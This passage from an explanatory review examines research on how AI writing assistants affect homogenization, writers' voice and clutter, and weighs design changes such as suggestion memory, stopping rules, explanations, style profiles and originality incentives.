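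de Rooij and Biskjaer also looked at later, unaided tasks in their analysis of 19 studies. According to Dolan, they found signs that answers remained more alike after people stopped using AI, but they call this evidence preliminary because it comes from only a few studies. They compare it to fixation, a familiar effect in psychology in which seeing examples narrows the ideas people have afterwards. A colleague's examples can do that too, though millions of people don't all have the same colleague.

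Researchers do not yet know whether years of assistance erode creative skill. Gupta and Shabista (2026) treat this erosion as a hypothesis and propose ways to test it in *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis*. For prose, a good test would compare what the same people wrote unaided before and long after a period of assistance, and make the same comparison for people who had no assistant. Researchers would also need to keep the suggestions to see which habits came from them.

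### From the screen into speech

Such habits might also appear in speech, since people usually talk without an assistant. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura and colleagues (2024) found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", became more common in academic talks on YouTube after the chatbot's release.

This is a correlation across many speakers, and it doesn't show which of them used ChatGPT. Some may have read from a script that a model had edited, in which case the talk wasn't really unassisted. Others may have changed their habits, imitated something they had just read, or picked up "delve" from a colleague's paper without ever using ChatGPT. The data can't distinguish between these possibilities. They also don't measure skill, since saying "delve" doesn't make anyone a worse speaker.

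## Explanations, memory and suggestions that build on each other

Designers can change how an assistant helps, though they can't control which habits a writer keeps afterward. *If You Had to Pitch Your Ideal Software* (Stadler, Katins and colleagues, 2025), which reports the user-scenario study, proposes four untested changes to its assistant. The assistant could explain its suggestions more fully, store earlier suggestions, build each suggestion on the last, and sometimes advise people to shorten or delete text. The paper gives each idea only a sentence or two, so it helps to work out what each would do for one writer.

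### Three requests with the same draft

Suppose Nadia, who sorts repair requests for a housing association, is writing a user scenario about her job. (The draft and all the suggestions here are invented.) So far she has this:

> I work for a housing association. Every morning I open a spreadsheet of repair requests and mark each one urgent or routine. Then our maintenance manager books the plumbers and electricians.

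A writer asks the assistant for help, reads the suggestion, changes "Then" to "Afterwards" and asks again. She adds a comma and asks a third time.

The prompts that Stadler and colleagues published give the model the current draft but none of its earlier suggestions. The model therefore gets almost the same text each time Nadia requests a suggestion, and the probability of each suggestion barely changes. Suppose each question has a 60% chance of being about her challenges, a 30% chance of being about her goals, and a 10% chance of being about the spreadsheet. The chance that three requests produce questions on three different topics is 6 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1, or about 11%. The other 89% of the time, Nadia gets at least one question twice, perhaps in slightly different words.

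The draft works as a memory of the suggestions she used, but not of the ones she turned down. If she writes about her challenges, the draft shows this and the model can move on. But if she decides not to answer the question, nothing in the draft records that decision.

The table shows what she might get from four versions of the assistant.

| What the assistant works from | First request | Second request | Third request |
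|---|---|---|---|
| The draft only | What makes sorting the requests difficult? | What challenges do you face in your work? | What would you like to improve? |
| The draft and its past suggestions | What makes sorting the requests difficult? | What would you like to improve? | Which columns does your spreadsheet have? |
| The same, with locks and a stopping rule | What makes sorting the requests difficult? | What would you like to improve? | No more suggestions for this draft. |
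| The draft and an instruction to build on the last suggestion | What makes sorting the requests difficult? | Which of these difficulties takes up the most time? | What would software have to do to save you that time? |

### What memory changes

With conversation memory, the model also receives a record of what it has already suggested. This should stop most of the repetition, provided the model is told what the record is for. However, it may make clutter worse, because an assistant that must always offer something new will ask about minor details, such as the columns in the spreadsheet, once it has used up the important questions. In the user-scenario study, people already got trivial suggestions when their texts were nearly complete, and memory alone would have made these suggestions start sooner.

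A model may also follow its earlier replies too closely. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge examine 729 replies that GPT-5.2 gave in real conversations. The judge found that 14% of them wrongly carried something over from the model's earlier replies. In one conversation, a user moved a story to a new location, and the model confused it with the previous one. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text, all 96 of the errors they retested disappeared. This result was almost certain, since a model can't carry over something it never received, but it shows that the length of the conversation alone didn't cause the errors.

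Huang and colleagues also tried replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary. Across four models, an AI judge often rated the resulting answers at least as good as those based on the full record, and they were about 25% shorter. This suggests that Nadia's assistant could keep a short log, with entries like "Asked about challenges, no answer yet", instead of a transcript. However, the study tested answers to chatbot users, not suggestions to people working on a draft. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) finds that the effect of a model's own earlier replies depends on the turn, so one fixed rule about what to keep may not suit every request.

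It also matters what kind of information the memory stores. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemBubble*, tested five systems that store information from past conversations for later use. They asked six models 1,000 open-ended questions, each ten times, and grouped answers that would be equally useful to the user. If $p_j$ is the share of answers in group $j$, their measure of variety is the entropy

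$$H=-\sum_j p_j\log_2 p_j$$

Entropy is 0 when all ten answers amount to the same thing, and 1 when they split evenly between two. With the memory systems, entropy was 34% lower on average than with no memory. All ten answers were equivalent in about a third of cases, compared with 6% without memory. Giving the models the complete past conversations instead hardly changed the average entropy.

These systems picked out parts of the user's history that seemed relevant, such as a preference the user had once expressed. If Nadia's assistant stored "wants to save time", its questions might keep returning to time, even though her real problem is that tenants phone her all day. A log of past suggestions could make the questions more varied, because the model could use it to avoid repeating itself, but it could also confine Nadia to the model's first idea. If the first entry is about difficulty sorting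 requests, later questions may treat sorting as the subject of the scenario.

No trial appears to have compared the same writing assistant with and without a memory of its own suggestions, so we don't know whether memory would reduce repetition in practice or how it would affect the texts.

### When a lock opens

Stadler and colleagues suggest that the assistant could store its earlier suggestions and lock them "until a certain condition is fulfilled". They don't name the condition or explain what a lock does. It could stop the assistant from repeating a suggestion, or keep the assistant on that suggestion until the writer has dealt with it. The first reading is more likely, because they offer the idea as a way to avoid repetition. Under the second, the assistant would ask Nadia the question about her challenges three times.

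The following pseudocode uses the first reading and the seven topics from the study's prompts. Every topic starts out open.

```
topics = job, routine, duties, tools, colleagues, challenges, goals

each time the writer asks for help:
    for each topic:
        if the draft covers it, or the writer has dismissed it:
            close it for good
        else if it is locked after its first suggestion,
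                and the draft has gained 30 words since then:
            unlock it

    if any topic is open:
        ask about the first open topic, then lock it
    else if a passage serves no topic and has not come up before:
        ask whether the reader needs it
    else:
        show "No more suggestions for this draft" and stop
```

Nadia's draft already covers the first five topics, so the assistant asks about challenges and locks that topic. She changes "Then" to "Afterwards", which adds no words, so the topic stays locked and the assistant asks about goals on her second request. On her third request, both topics are locked and the draft has nothing to cut, so the assistant stops.

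What happens next depends on what she does:

- If she writes that tenants' descriptions are often too vague to tell a dripping tap from a flood, she has named a challenge, and the topic closes for good.
- If she dismisses the question, it also closes for good. This requires a button that the assistant in the study didn't have.
- If she writes 40 words about her goals without naming a difficulty, the lock opens and she gets the question about challenges once more.

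A writer can get at most two of these questions on each topic, so no more than 14 in total. The threshold of 30 words is arbitrary. The hardest step is deciding whether the draft covers a topic. This would probably require a model, and its output could vary, as the completeness score may have done. But the writer wouldn't see a percentage that she could try to raise.

A program for schools comes close to the second kind of lock. *eRevise+RF* (Liu, Litman and colleagues, 2025) describes its use by 406 American pupils in grades 4 to 8, who each wrote an essay about an article and revised it twice. After the first draft, the program gave them advice from a set of messages written by experts, such as to add more evidence. After the second, it judged whether they had followed the advice. Those who had could move on to a new skill, while the others got help with another attempt. In one message,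 the program told pupils that their new evidence was very similar to what they already had.

In essays about fighting poverty in Kenya, experts counted an average of 2.20 pieces of evidence in the first drafts, 2.79 in the second and 2.93 in the third. The pupils got feedback on their revisions only before the third draft, so most of the improvement came before the program's lock could have had any effect. The pupils may have had less to add by the third draft, because the program recognised only four evidence topics. Liu and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of writing another draft.

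The program's judgements were imperfect too. Its F1 score for recognising successful revisions was 0.70, and most of its errors were failed revisions that it counted as successful, so it tended to open the lock too early. If Nadia's assistant made a similar error, it would close the topic of challenges before she had named one and never ask her about it again.

### Two kinds of foundation

The last idea about repetition is to change the prompt so that the model builds each suggestion on the previous one. Stadler and colleagues contrast this with "tricking" the model into suggesting something different. The suggestions would follow one line of thought instead of jumping from challenges to goals.

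The last row of the table shows how this can go wrong when each suggestion builds on the previous one instead of on anything Nadia wrote. She hasn't answered the first question, but the assistant then asks which of "these difficulties" takes up the most time, as if she had listed several. In the third question, it asks her to design software that would solve a problem she may not have.

Models are prone to this kind of mistake. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports tests in which a simulated user revealed a task bit by bit. In the maths and coding tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model first tried to answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. The models relied too much on their earlier attempts, and their answers became longer and "bloated". Some of the gap may reflect differences between the conversations, because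 the researchers didn't control when the models answered. But prompting a model to build on its last suggestion would encourage the same habit.

It would be safer for the assistant to build on the writer's answer. If Nadia has written that tenants' descriptions are too vague, the assistant could next ask what she does when she can't tell how urgent a repair is. Some of the few-shot suggestions in the study did this by asking how to improve something the writer had already described as a challenge. Stadler and colleagues thought this tied the parts of a scenario together. If the draft hasn't changed, a foundation prompt has nothing new to build on, and the assistant should use the log instead.

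A writer can also use a suggestion as a foundation by developing it instead of pasting it in, though Stadler and colleagues did not mean the word in that sense here. Suppose the assistant gives Nadia the key point "vague descriptions". She might write, "Last week a tenant reported a 'water problem'. It was a flood." The idea came from the assistant, but the example and the words are hers. If the assistant instead offered the full sentence "Vague descriptions lead to inefficient prioritisation" and she pasted it in, she would add nothing of her own.

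The two kinds of foundation don't depend on each other. An assistant could write a series of polished paragraphs, each building on the last, and Nadia could paste them all in. An assistant with no memory could instead ask one good question that she develops into half a page. Changing the prompt affects what the model builds on, but how much is left for the writer to do depends on the form of the suggestion.

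Where a suggestion appears may also matter. *AnchoredAI* (2025) compares a chat window with a system that attaches comments to particular passages and keeps track of changes to the text. People who got the attached comments made more targeted revisions and felt more control and ownership, but it took them somewhat more mental effort. That fits the second sense of foundation, since a comment beside a sentence gives the writer something to work on. The comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from keeping track of changes.

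### Advice to cut

None of these changes would shorten a text that is already too long. Stadler and colleagues therefore propose adding editing guidelines to the prompt, so that the model can suggest changing or deleting words and whole passages.

The case for this is fairly strong, because feedback usually makes texts longer. Pupils who used eRevise+RF added about five sentences and deleted about two between their first and second drafts. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compares AI assistants that ranged from objective to strongly flattering. People who got objective feedback on their drafts added 14.65 words on average, while the other groups added between 6.69 and 8.88. The study detected no difference in the quality of the final texts. Adding more text therefore didn't guarantee a better one, although the study may have missed a small improvement and doesn't show that cutting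 would have helped.

However, a model may cut the wrong things. An assistant that looks for unnecessary detail might propose deleting the flood because it is an anecdote, although a software designer would probably remember it longer than anything else in the scenario. It might propose deleting Rosa's sentence about her daughter's coat for the same reason. The pseudocode therefore has the assistant ask whether the reader needs a passage, and the writer decides. It asks only once, so a writer who wants to keep the flood doesn't have to justify it every time she clicks.

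### Explanations from the model and from the writer

The assistant in the user-scenario study gave few reasons for its suggestions, partly because its prompt told it to leave out explanations that weren't part of the task. Stadler and colleagues hope fuller explanations would make its output more reasonable and reliable. An explanation might help the writer recognise a bad suggestion, but it doesn't make the suggestion any better.

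Nadia's assistant could add a sentence to its first question: "The designers need to know what the new software should fix." She can check this reason against what she knows about her readers and use it to work out what sort of answer would be useful. But the assistant could also say, "Strong scenarios describe at least three challenges." This sounds like expert advice, but she can't easily check it, and if she can think of only one challenge, she may invent two more.

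The experiments on decisions found both effects. Explanations helped when they made it much easier to spot mistakes, as in the hardest mazes. But a writer can rarely check the reason for a suggestion as easily as someone can see that a line in a maze goes through a wall.

The nearest trial with writers is *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 48 students to three kinds of AI feedback on short argumentative essays. One group got an overall score, a general comment and a chat window. The second got a rubric (a table of criteria and levels) with a score for each criterion and the same kind of chat. The third got a rubric that explained why the essay had reached one level and not a higher one, and offered edits to reach the higher one. Each student also revised two essays without AI, one before using the feedback and one after.

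| | Comment and chat | Rubric and chat | Rubric with explanations and edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain in score with AI feedback (out of 100) | 16.2 | 23.8 | 30.8 |
| How much more people gained in the last unaided revision than in the first | 4.2 | 6.3 | 9.7 |

The group with explanations did best, even after the help stopped. But these people could also get edits at the click of a button, while the others had to ask for them in the chat, so we can't tell from the trial how much the explanations contributed. While people were using the feedback, the third group's lead over the second on this score could be due to chance by the researchers' strict standard, though there was a clear difference on a second AI score. All the scores in the table came from an AI that used the same rubric as the feedback, so people may partly have learned what it rewards. Two English tutors scored half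 of the essays and largely agreed with the AI's totals, which makes it more likely that the essays really improved.

Bai and colleagues also point out that a model's explanation can sound plausible without reflecting how the model produced its score. No trial appears to have given two groups of writers the same suggestions and explained them to only one.

Having the writer give the reasons may work better. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave students in a data science course eight AI suggestions for a proposal they had just written. Four were sound and four had deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. About half of the 129 students in the main comparison only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while the rest also had to justify each decision in writing.

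Students who had to justify their decisions accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% in the other group. They accepted slightly more of the sound ones (86% compared with 81%), though that difference could be due to chance. This is a better result than in the meal experiment, where forcing functions didn't lead people to make more good choices overall. The study can't show whether students did better because they wrote down their reasons or just because they took more time over each decision.

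Many of the reasons students gave were thin. One student accepted the invented theory because "extra evidence always nice", and some rejected every flawed suggestion with the words "Not really necessary". Students who accepted the flawed suggestion to put the hypothesis after a long background section often repeated the assistant's claim that this would improve the flow or readability. This is good evidence that a stated reason can give a suggestion false authority, although the trial didn't compare suggestions with and without reasons.

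Tao and colleagues could count mistakes because they had planted them. If Nadia had to justify accepting "Vague descriptions lead to inefficient prioritisation", she could truthfully write that it is correct and clear. Having to justify it might make her notice that she would never say "prioritisation", but the trial didn't test whether people kept more of their own voice. Justifying every suggestion would also be a nuisance in an email, so the requirement suits a class better than everyday writing.

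### Whether better suggestions lead to more requests

An assistant that explains itself, never repeats itself and builds on what the writer has said would be more useful than the one in the user-scenario study, but it would also give people more reason to keep asking. Repetition is annoying, but writers can take it as a sign that the assistant has nothing left to offer. Kailing, the doctoral student, relied on ChatGPT less once she noticed that it kept giving her the same ideas. Writers would lose this sign if the assistant used memory to avoid repeating itself.

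Tools that help people judge suggestions don't necessarily make them less dependent on those suggestions. Kim, Le and colleagues (2024), in *How Non-native English Speakers Use, Assess, and Select AI-Generated Paraphrases*, gave 22 people a paraphrasing tool with five aids for assessing its suggestions. People used the aids to choose among paraphrases, but they relied heavily on the paraphrasing throughout the writing process. This reliance may have been what they needed, since it is hard to judge whether a sentence sounds right in a second language. But such aids may make people more comfortable with heavy use instead of reducing it.

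The essay trial provides some evidence to the contrary. Participants given explanations and ready-made edits went through fewer rounds of revision than those given general comments, and their unaided revision improved more. The vagueness of the general comments seems to have led to the extra rounds. One participant who received them complained that the feedback "remained static" after changes to the essay, much as Nadia's would. But a participant given explanations and edits worried that the tool "might just keep generating longer and longer texts". Each person used the feedback on only two essays within an hour, so the trial can't show whether people would come to depend on it over months.

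A stopping rule would limit the requests whichever effect is stronger. It would also make "No more suggestions for this draft" an acceptable answer, so the assistant would not have to produce another suggestion each time it is asked. A determined writer could still paste the draft into another chatbot and start again.

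## Forms of help that leave more of the writing to the writer

A stopping rule limits how many suggestions a writer gets. Other researchers have tried to change how people use suggestions without limiting the number, for example by showing writers how much they have borrowed or by paying them to be original.

### Making borrowing visible or costly

People may take more of a suggestion's wording than they realise, so Welzel and Vincent built an editor that shows writers how closely their draft matches any AI text they have consulted. Writers paste that text into the editor, and bars beside the draft update with every change, but the editor doesn't stop anyone from copying.

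Four undergraduates tried the editor by writing three paragraphs each, on a topic of their choice and with any chatbot they liked. One saw a bar jump after pasting in a passage and found this helpful. Another tried to push the bars down. A third was reassured that the score for structure was lower than expected. The fourth said, "I could rely more on it from what I'm seeing on the panel."

That isn't necessarily a mistake, since Welzel and Vincent wanted people to choose their own level of AI use, and this student may have been more cautious than the task required. But the bars don't mark how much is too much, so a student may take a low reading as permission to use more AI. The same student always ran finished papers through AI detectors and thought the bars would save time. Someone who uses the bars in place of a detector may care more about looking original than about doing their own thinking.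 If the score is based on shared words, they can lower it by swapping in synonyms while keeping the AI's argument. That kind of score would also barely reflect ideas taken from an outline.

The trial had four participants and no comparison group, so it can only show how some writers might react. The editor also relies on writers to paste in the suggestions they use, and anyone who forgets gets a score that is too low.

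*Nonslop* (Edwards and Togelius, 2026) describes a harsher approach, a browser game in which using a suggested word breaks the rules. Players answer short prompts, such as a request to describe the sky, while a small language model predicts each next word. In easy mode, typing the predicted word triggers screen effects and adds to a count of offences. In hard mode, the game also rejects the word, so the player has to find another. Very common words such as "the" are exempt.

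The researchers analysed 214 answers from 74 players. In 73.8% of the answers, the player never tried to use a suggested word, and in only 7.5% did they try more than once. Edwards and Togelius think people may accept so many suggestions in commercial tools more because of how companies design them than because they want the help. That is possible, but every player faced a penalty, so we don't know how many suggested words they would have used without one. Most players also had few chances to try a suggested word, because the largest group, 54 of the 74, averaged nine words per answer.

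Players tried suggested words more often when they had to explain something (0.79 times per answer) than when they had to invent something (0.12 times). They may have wanted more help with facts. But the game can't distinguish a borrowed word from one the player was about to type anyway, and explanations probably contain more words that a model can predict.

Banning predictable words makes a text less like the model's, but not necessarily closer to the writer's own voice. Someone describing the sky may want to write "blue", and the ban forces her to choose another word, even if she would never normally use it. In a survey of seven players, some said they had substituted synonyms or rearranged sentences, while others had chosen more emotionally specific words.

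Only 141 of the 303 people who tried to load the game succeeded, mainly because the model had to run in their own browser. A commercial version could avoid that problem, but few people would want an email program that rejects words they type.

### Suggestions in the writer's own style

An assistant could instead offer words that the writer might have chosen. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) tested this with 176 people, who each wrote three texts of at least 200 words: an email without AI, a project proposal with ordinary suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", which the program presented as a style and tone coach. Suggestions appeared only on request, one sentence at a time and in grey, and writers could accept part of a sentence.

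Half the participants also supplied a sample of their earlier writing. GPT-4o summarised each sample as five characteristics, including formality and sentence structure, and the program added this style profile to its instructions for every suggestion.

| | Proposal, compared with the email | Cover letter, compared with the email | With a style profile, compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of ownership (1 to 7) | −1.03 | −0.85 | +0.43 |
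| Mental workload (1 to 7) | −0.88 | −0.91 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| Quality (1 to 7) | −0.28 | −0.18 (could be chance) | −0.01 (could be chance) |
| Share of text from the AI | +31 points | +28 points | +5 points |

The last column is the most reliable, because the researchers decided at random who got a profile. The first two compare different kinds of text, so people may have felt less ownership of the proposal partly because of the kind of text it was. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether the coach made any difference.

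The profile restored 40% to 50% of the lost sense of ownership. People who had one also took more text from the AI, but only by five percentage points, or about ten words in a 200-word letter.

Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the finished texts resembled the participants' unaided writing. If the suggestions did sound like the writers, those ten words are no cause for concern, because a job applicant loses little by accepting a sentence she would happily have written herself. But the paper's examples give some reason for doubt. One person, whose sample was a personal statement for graduate school, got the suggestion "I thrive in dynamic environments where innovation meets impact". Someone without a profile got "leverage my technical expertise and innovative mindset". The researchers present the first as matching the writer's voice and the second as generic, but an employer would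 struggle to tell them apart.

Providing a writing sample may also have made people feel that they had contributed something, even if it hardly changed the suggestions. To test this, researchers could collect samples from all participants and secretly give half the participants ordinary suggestions.

A sense of ownership is therefore weak evidence that a writer has kept her voice, and a good imitation could make overreliance harder to notice. In Bhat and colleagues' interviews, some people rejected suggestions because they didn't sound like their own writing. A style profile would remove that warning sign, but the ideas would still come from the model. Suppose Rosa's assistant has learned that she writes short, blunt sentences. After "The heating has been off since Sunday", it suggests "The bedroom's damp. Fix it." She is more likely to accept this than "we would appreciate a prompt repair",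 and she may still never mention her daughter's coat.

Style profiles could help with one problem while hiding another. They suit a cover letter, where the applicant supplies the facts and wants help with phrasing, better than an essay in which a student is supposed to work out her own argument. They also require people to share private writing, and a single sample may be misleading, since someone who submits a personal statement for graduate school may not want to sound like that in a note to a neighbour.

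### Rewards for standing out

Participants in most experiments have little reason to care whether their text resembles other people's, while a college applicant has a strong reason to care. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) tested whether such a motive changes how people use a chatbot. In one experiment, 200 people wrote a short story, and in another, 400 wrote a pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group worked alone, and the rest had to use GPT-5 mini at least once but could then use it as they liked. Among both those who worked alone and those who used the chatbot, half competed for bonuses that went only to the most original texts, and the others could all earn a bonus by meeting a quality standard.

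Among AI users who wrote camera pitches, those competing on originality produced more varied texts by six of seven embedding measures. The story results mostly pointed the same way but could have been due to chance. Even with the originality bonus, AI users' texts were less varied than those of people who wrote alone.

The participants often started from very similar material. Most AI users asked for at least one complete draft, and many of the chatbot's stories began with "I woke up in". As measured by embeddings, the first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the final texts. Participants therefore removed much of this similarity as they revised, with or without further help from the chatbot.

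To measure how much of each pitch came from the chatbot, Jo and Raghavan divided the pitch into overlapping three-word sequences and counted those that first appeared in the chatbot's answers, leaving out any that the participant had typed in the request. If Rosa asks a chatbot to tidy up "my daughter wears a coat indoors" and it keeps those words, they count as hers. By this measure, the typical AI user competing on originality took 67% of the pitch from the chatbot, compared with 87% for the typical user aiming for quality.

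The first group put hardly any more effort into their requests for the pitches, so most of the extra variety probably came from their own editing. In the story experiment, people competing on originality spent up to 50% longer writing their requests, but their stories weren't clearly more varied. This suggests that someone who wants a distinctive text should edit the draft instead of asking for another one. But the participants chose their own methods, so the experiments didn't test this advice directly.

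For the pitches, the quality bonus rewarded people for communicating information about the camera, which gave them a reason to mention the same features, such as its zoom. Some of the gap may therefore exist because this bonus made pitches more alike, rather than because the other bonus made them more original. A third group with a flat payment would have helped to separate these effects.

An AI judge gave slightly lower marks for technique and communication to the pitches written for the originality bonus. But these pitches were still more varied than others with the same mark, so the extra variety did not come only from worse writing.

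People with more AI experience tended to take more of the chatbot's text, and their requests were not noticeably more sophisticated. Many heavy users still felt in charge and talked about adapting the drafts to their own voice or taste.

Jo and Raghavan suggest that teachers could apply the idea by giving marks for originality and personal voice.

### More assistants, or a more specific request

If one assistant steers everyone towards the same ideas, two different ones might do so less. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, asked people to write an argumentative essay and a creative one, with five minutes for each. Some worked alone, some had either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6, and others had both at once. Paired assistants had different jobs. On the argumentative essay, one raised counterarguments while the other commented on logic and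 evidence. Each comment was at most 50 words and was meant to offer suggestions instead of finished solutions.

The researchers used a model to extract each essay's key points and compared their embeddings. Similarity averaged 0.735 for people who worked alone, 0.748 for those with one assistant and 0.737 for those with two. Having one assistant made the points significantly more alike than having none. The difference between one assistant and two could be due to chance ($p = 0.065$), so the experiment doesn't establish that a second assistant preserves variety.

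Even a clear difference would have been hard to explain, because the pair combined two models with two roles, and one model playing both roles might have done just as well. Kumar and colleagues also excluded 172 of their 419 recruits for failing an attention check or writing too little. If the assistants affected who wrote enough to stay in the study, the remaining groups may not be fully comparable.

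The second assistant also made writing more tiring. Both kinds of help improved the essays by about a quarter to a third of a point on a five-point scale, with no clear difference between them. But people with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused and found the support less helpful. One said the comments popping up from both assistants made them "less focused and less sure about my direction".

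Giving a single assistant a more specific instruction takes less effort. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini rewrite 1,375 student essays about car-free cities or the US electoral college, using three instructions. GPT-5 then scored the essays on cohesion (how well the parts of an essay connected) and argument depth (how many steps of reasoning linked its claims to its evidence). The percentages show how much the variance of these scores changed.

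| Instruction | Quality (1 to 6) | Variance in cohesion | Variance in argument depth | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original essays) | 2.69 | – | – | 3,173 |
| Improve the essay | 4.55 | −78% | −47% | 2,865 |
| Strengthen the argument, add counterarguments and improve coherence | 4.23 | −68% | +89% | 5,111 |
| Rewrite it in your own way | 4.74 | −69% | −52% | 2,887 |

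The loss of variance in cohesion is hard to regret, because it came mainly from the least cohesive essays catching up. When the model was asked only to improve the essays, the bottom third rose from 2.09 to 4.07 out of 5 for cohesion, while the top third rose from 3.49 to 4.12.

Inoshita and colleagues conclude that a specific instruction can make essays more varied instead of more alike, because the scores for argument depth became more varied. But they measured how deep the arguments were without comparing their content, and depth scores can spread out even as essays come to share an argument. This would happen if the model gave every student the same objection to the electoral college but developed it in one paragraph for some and in three for others.

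The specific instruction also made the essays 61% longer. Some of the extra length was needed for counterarguments, but the model had only been told what to strengthen and add, not what to cut. The user-scenario assistant had much the same weakness.

No students took part in the rewriting, so nobody could reject a change. A student might have deleted half of the new material, or accepted all of it because it looked thorough. The model that scored the essays was also made by the same company as the model that rewrote them, and models may give higher scores to prose like their own.

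A specific request seems more useful when it limits what the model may change, as Abdulhai and colleagues' request for grammar corrections alone did.

### Planning first or revising last

Writers can also decide which part of the work to keep for themselves. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of dividing the work by passing stories along a chain of contributors. The first planned a story and the second wrote it. Two rounds followed in which one contributor reviewed the story and another revised it. In some chains a different person did each job, and in others GPT-4 Turbo did everything. In the rest, people did one kind of job and the model did the others.

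The study included 333 writers and 427 story versions, and a separate group of 227 people rated the stories' creativity. The table shows how much the final stories differed from others written for the same prompt, calculated as 1 minus the average similarity of their embeddings.

| Job done by people | Difference between final stories | What happened to their work |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.36 | The model wrote the story and revised it twice |
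| Writing | 0.28 | The model revised the story twice |
| Reviewing | 0.21 | The model decided how to use their comments |
| Revising | 0.40 | The second revision was final |

For comparison, the difference averaged 0.19 in the chains without people and 0.53 in those without a model. Planning and revising therefore preserved much more variety than reviewing, which was no better than leaving people out. The gap between planning and revising could be due to chance ($p = 0.06$). Each chain also had two human revisers but only one human planner, which gave revising an advantage.

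First drafts that the model wrote from a person's plan were about as varied as first drafts that people wrote from the model's plan. But when the model revised both sets, it removed about twice as much variety from the drafts people had written. Li and colleagues suggest that the model kept most of the events in a person's plan but replaced much of the wording in a person's draft. If so, a writer's contribution is more likely to survive if she puts it into the ideas or makes her changes after the model has finished.

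The researchers recommend planning as the best compromise because they believe it adds variety without making the stories less creative. The evidence that it doesn't reduce creativity is weaker. Average creativity ratings ranged from 4.54 out of 7 for stories that people had revised to 5.33 for those they had only reviewed, but none of the differences between the four jobs were statistically significant. The researchers also recruited people for each job separately instead of assigning them at random, and they used GPT-4 Turbo, which is an old model.

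The writers lost little enjoyment. People enjoyed reviewing less than writing, but their enjoyment of the other jobs did not clearly differ. Reviewers felt they had contributed as much as the others, although their comments had little effect on variety.

Planning alone doesn't prevent homogenization. In Jo and Raghavan's story experiment, everyone had up to five minutes to plan without AI, yet the stories written with the chatbot were still more alike by several measures than those written without it. The experiment had no group that skipped planning, so we can't tell how much planning helped. Some benefit would fit what Bhat and colleagues saw with film reviewers, who kept the ideas they already had.

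Revising last may not preserve a writer's voice. Li and colleagues mostly measured what the stories were about, and several strangers contributed to each one, so there was no single voice to preserve. Baumler and colleagues found that editing a model's draft tends to leave much of its style in place. Someone who wants to keep her voice as well as her ideas would probably do better to write the draft herself and then ask only for corrections.

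People may be better than models at removing clutter. An AI program classified the changes made in the all-human and all-model chains. People often dropped or transformed parts of a story, while the models mostly reworded and elaborated on what was there. In one chain, the heroine fell from a cliff at the end, and a person changed the ending so that another character caught her.

### Which harm each change addresses

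None of these studies tested whether a change made texts less cluttered, so the table mentions clutter only where there is indirect evidence.

| Change | Harm it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Live similarity bars | Voice, if writers respond by borrowing less | Very weak: four students and no comparison group |
| Penalties for suggested words | Voice, but avoiding a model's words may not restore the writer's own | Weak: every player faced a penalty |
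| Style profiles | Voice, mainly how much the text feels like the writer's | Moderate for a sense of ownership; untested for whether readers would recognise the writer |
| Rewards for originality | Homogenization | Moderate: two randomised experiments, with a clear effect in one |
| Two specialised assistants | Homogenization | Weak: the advantage over one assistant could be chance |
| A more specific instruction | Homogenization of argument depth; may add clutter | Weak: no students took part, and nobody compared what the arguments said |
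| A person plans first | Homogenization | Moderate: a large difference, but no random assignment and an old model |
| A person revises last | Homogenization, and perhaps clutter | Moderate for homogenization, with the same limitations; indirect for clutter |
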